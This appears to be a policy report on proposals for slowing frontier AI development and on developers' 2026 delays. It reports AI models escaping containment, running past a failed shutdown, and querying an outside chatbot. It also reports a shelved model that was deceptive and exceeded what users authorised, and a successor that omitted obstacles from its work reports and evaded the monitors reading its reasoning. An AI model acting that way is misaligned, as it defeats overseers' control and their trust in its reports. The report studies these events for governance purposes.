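A legal waiting period would need exact definitions. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could make many small improvements that each fell below the threshold. It could also use a nearly finished model for research before training officially ended and the waiting period began. Some work helps both safety and capabilities. For example, a tool that finds faults in training code makes the next model safer and quicker to build. During its own trial, Anthropic still lets staff use a new model for safety and security research once they have confirmed that internal use is safe, according to Mynavi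 News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Only someone with access to a company's logs and staff could tell whether it was keeping to the purpose of the rule.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to provide that access. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that they would check at "the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. They would also report incidents and assess both the finished model and how it was trained. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports that they would have permissions and tools similar to those of employees who do comparable risk assessments.

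An evaluator could also help rivals trust each other, for example by telling OpenAI that Anthropic was observing a waiting period, without revealing how the new Claude worked. According to 龙 in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, Amodei suggested in a September interview that evaluators might also tell companies how fast a pace they could keep up with, which could help set the speed limit.

Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But the evaluators in his proposal would be less independent. The New Indian Express observes that the supervisor employs bank examiners, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators, signs a contract with them and keeps a narrow power to redact what they write. David Sacks has complained that METR, the obvious candidate for the job, shares investors and staff with Anthropic. If a government agency chose the evaluators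 and paid them from a levy on all frontier developers, they would depend much less on the companies they evaluate.

Even independent examiners can fail if nobody acts on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 even though its supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses. OpenAI's own staff saw agents escaping their test environment weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators would therefore need to report to someone who could stop a training run.

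Companies have also given evaluators less access than they promised. Zvi writes that the companies are doing good things by letting evaluators in, but give them less access than an employee would have because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report were a sign of this. This secrecy matters less if the evaluator only has to confirm that a company is keeping a rule, but the rule then has to be simple enough for a yes or no answer.

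### Is it legal for competitors to slow down together?

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and naked limits on output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output, and that a safety argument would then be unlikely to succeed.

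In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of professional engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price and claimed that competition would lead to dangerous buildings. AI companies could try to distinguish their case by showing that they were preventing a harm to outsiders that customers' choices would not prevent, but they would be taking a serious legal risk.

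The legal risk of an agreement depends heavily on its wording and content. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement among companies to slow capability development with an agreement to fund joint safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it doesn't include a slowdown. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers research joint ventures, gives only partial protection.

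About a week after Amodei's September essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint is built from the companies' public statements, including what Amodei and Altman wrote about an antitrust waiver. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described the alleged harm as falling on paying subscribers. The case gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep them from discussing a limit, even though endorsing the same idea in public is not the same as agreeing on one.

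Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust waiver, judging by the reactions collected in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration and Antitrust*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing law was adequate. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern. His predecessor, Jonathan Kanter, said that companies could work together on genuine safety problems without an exemption.

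Competition law probably allows AI developers to share warnings. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission told companies that exchanging technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break competition law, and the agencies could extend the same approach to flaws in AI models. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption in July 2026 for AI companies that share threat information. But talks about release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation come much closer to what competition law forbids, according to Mondaq.

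Companies also lack up-to-date guidance. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Woodward's department has since considered new guidance on AI safety. Guidance would help, but it binds only the agencies that write it, so private plaintiffs could still sue.

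Opponents of an antitrust waiver fear that the largest companies would use safety talks to keep out smaller ones. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported this worry among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. The risk is real because a company that helps write a safety threshold can influence when its competitors may release their models. The risk would be smaller if the waiver covered only named limits, expired after a year or two and required a government official at every meeting.

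Governments could also avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the limit themselves, because companies that each obey a law have not made an agreement with one another.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay is the most detailed plan for such a law from the head of a frontier developer. Its five principles, as Mynavi News sets them out, would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

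1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks before they start training a frontier model, before they use it internally and before they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or an outside body that it approves, would test models and audit companies. Authorities could block a model's release, or its training and internal use, if it posed an unacceptable risk.
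3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every company would give independent evaluators employee-like access.
4. **A waiting period.** Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the period.
5. **Standards that rise with capability.** Authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

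Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Together these principles would be much stronger than a voluntary pledge, because they would give an agency something to measure, a way to inspect companies and the power to stop them.

How much they achieved would depend on the details. Zvi doubts that risk reports or audits would restrain a company that set out to satisfy only the letter of the rules. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked the essay but distrusted Anthropic. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He challenged Anthropic to back a bill that contained the five principles.

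### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred to rely on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

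The one-page accord, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees everything.

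The accord sets no limit on the pace of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard noted that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

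The accord may still prove useful. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that these might later become law. Trump has also considered a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. A government that later wanted to limit the pace of AI development could build on the outside audits. For now, though, a company that ignored the accord would lose only some goodwill.

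### What state laws already require

Some states have gone further than the federal government, but none of their laws on frontier AI includes a waiting period. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and summarize the risks from internal use for the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A similar law in Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

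| Amodei's principle | White House Accord | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training, internal use and release | Internal monitoring, with nothing published | Published frameworks; in California, summaries of risks from internal use |
| Testing and audits with power to block | An outside auditor without power to block | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | An outside evaluator, without employee-like access | None |
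| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | None | None |
| Standards that rise with capability | Voluntary standards, still to be written | Each developer writes its own |

Zvi's reading of Anthropic's record shows how easily a written duty can become a formality. The company produced a framework for SB 53 alongside its existing, separate safety policy, and he concludes that, if necessary, it will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

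California's whistleblower protections may matter more to a future slowdown than its reporting rules, because a company can't train a frontier model without many of its employees knowing. If any of them can safely report that the company broke a limit, it can hide the violation only if all of them stay silent.

### A ban instead of a speed limit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Its penalties are the toughest of these proposals, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what has been described as a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Amodei rejects a complete ban because he thinks people would never get the medical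 breakthroughs he expects from AI.

The pause is easier to enforce than the permanent ban. Inspectors can see whether a large training run is under way, but to enforce a ban on superintelligence they would have to predict a model's abilities before it existed or test it after it had already become dangerous. A limit on computing power could serve as a substitute, though it would block some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones. The act, like any American law, would not bind developers in China.

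### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is near the top, and Singh (2026) reported it in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* as part of Amodei's proposals for global talks. The lower levels are easier to agree on because governments would give up things they have little reason to want, but these levels would do little to slow AI development.

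The US and Chinese governments have only begun to talk about AI. They held their first meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng proposed a hotline for AI incidents. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, each side could use it to warn the other about a rogue AI anywhere in the world, or to explain an action by an autonomous system that might look like an attack.

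*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping ended their Washington summit later that month without a formal AI agreement. Amodei has since praised the White House for taking steps to set up the hotline. The hotline would not limit anything, and neither side could use it to check what the other was training. But it could change how each side sees the danger, and those views may be the more important obstacle.

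A model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, supports this view. In one version, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but having fewer chips does not make it stop. If that is right, sharing honest accounts of incidents could do more for a joint slowdown than export controls, which get much more space in Amodei's September essay.

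Others want a permanent forum. Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, written with help from OpenAI's Astra, would have Bessent and He lead quarterly meetings in a neutral country, with working groups in between. The talks would focus on dangers that neither country can prevent alone and leave out the wider rivalry. The Korea Times favours moving gradually from voluntary company pledges to binding rules and an international enforcement body.

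### Counting chips

Any agreement that limits training in the United States and China will have to limit computing power. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times, so an agreement between them could cover about 90%. Advanced chips also come from few factories, and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could start from sales records, count the chips in each declared data centre and look for any that were missing.

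They would then need to know what the chips were being used for. In one method, a developer records the data it uses in a training run and saves copies of the model along the way. An inspector picks a short stretch of the run at random, repeats it on trusted chips and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. The developer can't easily disguise the run, because a false record would fail to reproduce the model.

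Inspectors can detect cheating by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that keep tamper-proof records of their work, and its owner secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of those used for the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The sample needed would be about the same size in a data centre ten times as large, if the share misused were the same.

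These methods fail if the forbidden run uses undeclared chips. They also require hardware that both governments trust, and inspections that don't reveal a company's trade secrets or a country's military work. Much of this technology is unfinished. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up its development so that governments that distrust each other could rely on it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's November 2025 draft treaty relies heavily on counting chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, far fewer than GPT-4 is thought to have needed. It would also monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest unmonitored cluster, running at full speed, would take about two years to reach the limit on training runs.

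The treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to enforce. Without that ban, better methods would eventually let small clusters train dangerous models. But the ban is the hardest part of the treaty to check, because a few researchers can work out a new method with very little equipment. The institute accepts that the treaty would be costly for industry and financial markets, but considers the race to superintelligence worse.

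### What arms control shows

Cold War arms treaties mostly limited activities that the other side could observe. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but did not cover underground tests. The later SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Amodei offers as a model for a speed limit, capped missile launchers that satellites could count. Satellites cannot measure how fast an AI company improves its models, so a limit on data centres or the size of training runs would resemble SALT more closely than a limit on self-improvement would.

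But rivals have sometimes accepted much closer inspection. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. For years, they could watch what left the gates. This is a better precedent than banking for admitting evaluators from a rival country, though a forbidden training run inside a data centre is much harder to recognise than a missile at a factory gate.

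The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons without any system of inspection, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. Biological laboratories, like data centres, use much the same equipment for harmless and dangerous work. A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, at the lowest of Amodei's four levels, could have the same weakness unless each country could check the safeguards on the other's models.

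The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends using this experience to design checks that work even when trust is low. It also recommends giving the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond one group of countries. That could make the arrangement more acceptable to China, but a body with more members might take too long to set up, given the recent pace of AI progress.

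### What Asilomar shows

Biologists arranged a pause without a treaty. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might spread disease. Scientists generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach the following year.

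Asilomar shows that competing researchers can stop work for several months because of a shared worry, and can replace a general pause with precautions matched to the risk. Amodei's fifth principle follows the same pattern. The Asilomar scientists also had a specific question to answer during the pause, which made it easier to agree on when to end it.

Their situation was much easier in other ways. Most of them depended on public grants, so the institutes could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. They risked losing credit for a discovery, but few had companies or shareholders to answer to, and no government believed that the winner would dominate the world. The experiments also turned out to be much safer than some had feared. Frontier developers would have to sustain a slowdown with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, while competing with rivals who might never have agreed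 to it.

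## Do developers hold back when it costs them?

AI developers have not signed an agreement to slow down, so the best evidence of whether they would keep one is how they have acted individually. Several have held back a model or stopped a training run even though this put them at some disadvantage. In 2026 most of these delays lasted a few weeks, and rivals kept releasing models in the meantime.

### Before 2026

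In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs. At first it published only a version about one-twelfth the size of the full model, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news and spam. In August two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, almost nine months after the announcement, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay cost OpenAI little, since it had no product to sell.

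Anthropic gave up more in the summer of 2022, when it held back a working version of Claude, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI started that race anyway by releasing ChatGPT in November, and Anthropic didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

No leading developer paused after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. Within four months, Google had announced PaLM 2, Anthropic had released Claude 2, Meta had released Llama 2, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, had announced xAI. But nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months the letter asked for, so someone who looked only at the best model on sale could have wrongly concluded that developers had paused.

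In July 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model for the second time, a few days before it was due. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes Sam Altman saying the company needed time for more safety tests. That is a good reason for caution, because open weights can't be withdrawn once released. But the Chinese developer Moonshot had released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, that same week, and OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its own. OpenAI released its model about three weeks late.

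### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' capabilities outpaced the safety measures the policy required. It did not make this promise conditional on rivals doing the same. A 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

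In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to stop even if other developers did not. Under the new version of its policy, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it is ahead of other developers. If it had a two-month lead, it could stop waiting after two months even without such an argument.

Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the policy's most demanding requirements by itself.

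These are serious reasons, but Anthropic could have given them in 2023, when keeping the promise had little effect on its business. It withdrew the promise as its models approached the level at which keeping it could have seriously hurt that business. A rival or a government should therefore put little weight on a company's promise to stop even if others continue. The change is weaker evidence of how Anthropic behaves, because nine months later the company delayed a large training run although no rival had agreed to do the same.

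### A model for selected customers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. It was still limiting access in August, according to MacRumors (2026), because a model that finds software flaws can also exploit them. Apple, one of the companies with access, could use the model to fix flaws in its products before attackers had anything similar. If open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July, that head start would have ended between August and November.

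Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos to everyone else, though nobody outside the company knows how much they would have been worth. Mythos was much more expensive to use than its predecessor, so Anthropic might have struggled to serve the general public anyway. Anthropic also kept releasing other models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI later took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, limiting it to businesses at first when the rollout began on 3 September so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Anthropic's example may have influenced this decision, but so may government pressure. In June the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next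 model's release*.

### OpenAI stops and restarts

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It expanded its safety tests and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

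OpenAI went further on 18 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it gave the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons for strengthening its safeguards. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or would end, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. The phased release of Astra began 16 days later.

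A second halt followed a new accident. On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and used it to query an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

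OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The company decided not to continue training the model that had escaped and planned a fresh run, so it lost whatever it had already spent on that model. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI presents the halt as a competitive sacrifice made without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to similar standards.

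The company can point to improvements in its defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out its safeguards from training to release. They include a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI had begun rebuilding its research systems after the July attack, so the halt does not account for all of the improvement. The company admits that a more capable model might still get past its defences. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slows its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

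### The shelved model and its replacement

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

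OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the October launch would have taken place.

The replacement raises doubts about how much the delay achieved. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but it was somewhat more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That is close to one of the faults Jain had found in GPT-6.1, and OpenAI had seven weeks to fix the problem. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also notes that in some tests the new model was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 may still be much more honest than the model OpenAI shelved.

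### Anthropic slows down in November

In mid-August Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough and that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Four weeks later Amodei called for a joint slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, and Claude Fable 5.2 shortly before its own shares began trading on 19 November. These releases give no sign that Anthropic slowed down in the weeks after Amodei's essay, and METR's finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled cannot show whether it did, because that finding covers the year to October.

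The first costly steps became public in late November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. It also adopted the 14-day waiting period and postponed full internal use of one frontier model.

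Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the fullest account of the other measures. Anthropic has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers, the systems that detect misuse. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including some of the most senior, were moving. Amodei calls all these steps experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to keep any of them.

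Pausing general releases will lose Anthropic few sales until its next model would have been ready to sell, because it had just released Fable 5.2. Anthropic can also still use the unreleased models itself. Moving senior researchers is a much greater sacrifice because they immediately stop improving the next model.

Amodei considers six weeks a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments during the delay, which will recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If Lifland is right that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, Anthropic is giving up very little of its lead.

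Anthropic also reports that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, because a single flaw that let a rival steal a model could matter more than thousands of minor ones. Anthropic's own models did much of the searching, and AI models now find so many flaws that Apple has had to limit the reports it accepts from outside researchers.

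### Did rivals follow?

| Action in 2026 | Length | What the developer gave up | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos (April) | At least four months | Sales to most customers | OpenAI later limited GPT-6 Astra at first |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning (August) | Two weeks | Training time | Anthropic saw no need to slow; Meta pressed ahead |
| OpenAI halts its most capable models (September) | 11 days | Time and one training run | Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 |
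| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | About 2.5 to 7 weeks | An October launch | Google began releasing Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | At least six weeks | Time and the work of senior staff | OpenAI released GPT-6.2, and Google more Gemini 4 models |

Developers have copied each other's safeguards more readily than their delays. OpenAI adopted a limited release after Anthropic did, and began admitting outside evaluators two months after Amodei proposed them. This somewhat supports his idea of a "race to the top". But no developer has stopped training because another one did.

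Google is the clearest example. Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's direction in September, but Google released several Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, including Argon, Hydrogen and Neon. Zvi's *AI #195* describes Hydrogen as small and Neon as larger, so not all of them advanced the frontier, and Google may have tested them carefully. Still, the releases gave customers waiting for GPT-6.1 new alternatives.

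OpenAI nevertheless kept pace with its rivals. After its August and September halts, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index in late October, and GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 there in November. A frontier developer can therefore stop for a week or two, and cancel a release, without falling behind. But none of these cases comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, and a developer might behave very differently if its rivals had pulled ahead.

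Rivals' failure to match Anthropic's pause is also weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. The companies already face an antitrust lawsuit over their calls for a slowdown, and if a rival stopped for the same six weeks as Anthropic, the plaintiffs could cite that as evidence. Only five days passed between Amodei's November announcement and 5 December, which is too short a time to tell whether anyone will follow. OpenAI responded within hours, but it proposed shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence rather than a pause.

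### Restraint, marketing or ordinary delay?

Anthropic markets itself as the careful company, so a slowdown can help its business. When Amodei published his September essay, the company was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $2 trillion. TheWrap suggested that calling for a slowdown would also lower investors' expectations of how fast Anthropic should move.

The timing of the November measures fits this explanation less well. Amodei announced them 11 days after the shares began trading, when Anthropic had already raised $81.3 billion. If he had wanted to impress buyers, he should have announced them before the sale. A more cynical reading is that the company waited until after the sale because investors might dislike the measures. Investors showed no sign of disliking them, and the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, which was 19% above the offer price.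 One morning's trading proves little, but it counts against the idea that shareholders will punish any delay.

OpenAI had different incentives. Altman postponed its own share offering in September, saying that the safety situation made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". The delay was a real sacrifice if investors would have paid a high price for the shares, but less of one for a company facing a Senate investigation and lawsuits. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he also acknowledged that more effort on safety would have a downside, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

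Some of OpenAI's delays might have happened without any new concern for pacing. Any company whose system had broken into another firm would have reason to stop and repair its controls. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September. A company short of chips loses less by postponing a training run, because it can use them to serve customers. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product as well as a safety risk, so a company has a commercial reason to fix it.

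Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best evidence so far that a leading developer will slow down by choice. The company reports no accident that caused the delay, and moving senior staff to other work is a greater sacrifice than issuing a press release. Still, the sacrifice may be small, and large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons.

A delay is real even when its motive is commercial. Restraint may last longer if customers and investors reward it than if it depends on a chief executive's conscience. But such rewards also give companies a reason to exaggerate how much they hold back, which makes outside checks more important.

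Developers may not yet have faced the hardest test of their willingness to hold back. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control than anything on sale. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the options under discussion included never releasing such models and stopping the training of even stronger ones. Neither company had decided to take such steps for its whole next generation of models. If one of them does, it will lose much more than a few weeks.

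### What outsiders could check

Anyone can confirm that OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much its staff used the model internally or whether the launch would have been delayed anyway. The length of the September halt and the details of the failed shutdown come from OpenAI itself, although it had little reason to invent such an embarrassing account.

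OpenAI has since published figures on how its models' perplexity has changed. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and the company hopes it could become a common measure of progress. A common measure could eventually show whether a developer had slowed down. But the figures depend on OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some gains from step-by-step reasoning.

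Outside evaluators could check more under agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training records and unreleased models. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

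In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so rivals may not learn from them whether OpenAI is keeping to a slower pace.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators could confirm its delay fairly easily. Dated planning documents would show whether the company had intended to start pretraining in November, and records from its computing clusters would show whether a large run had begun.

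January will be a better test. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic's safety and security are not good enough by then, but outsiders cannot judge that decision unless they know what "good enough" means. If Anthropic gave its evaluators a written standard before the deadline, they could report whether the company had met it when training began.
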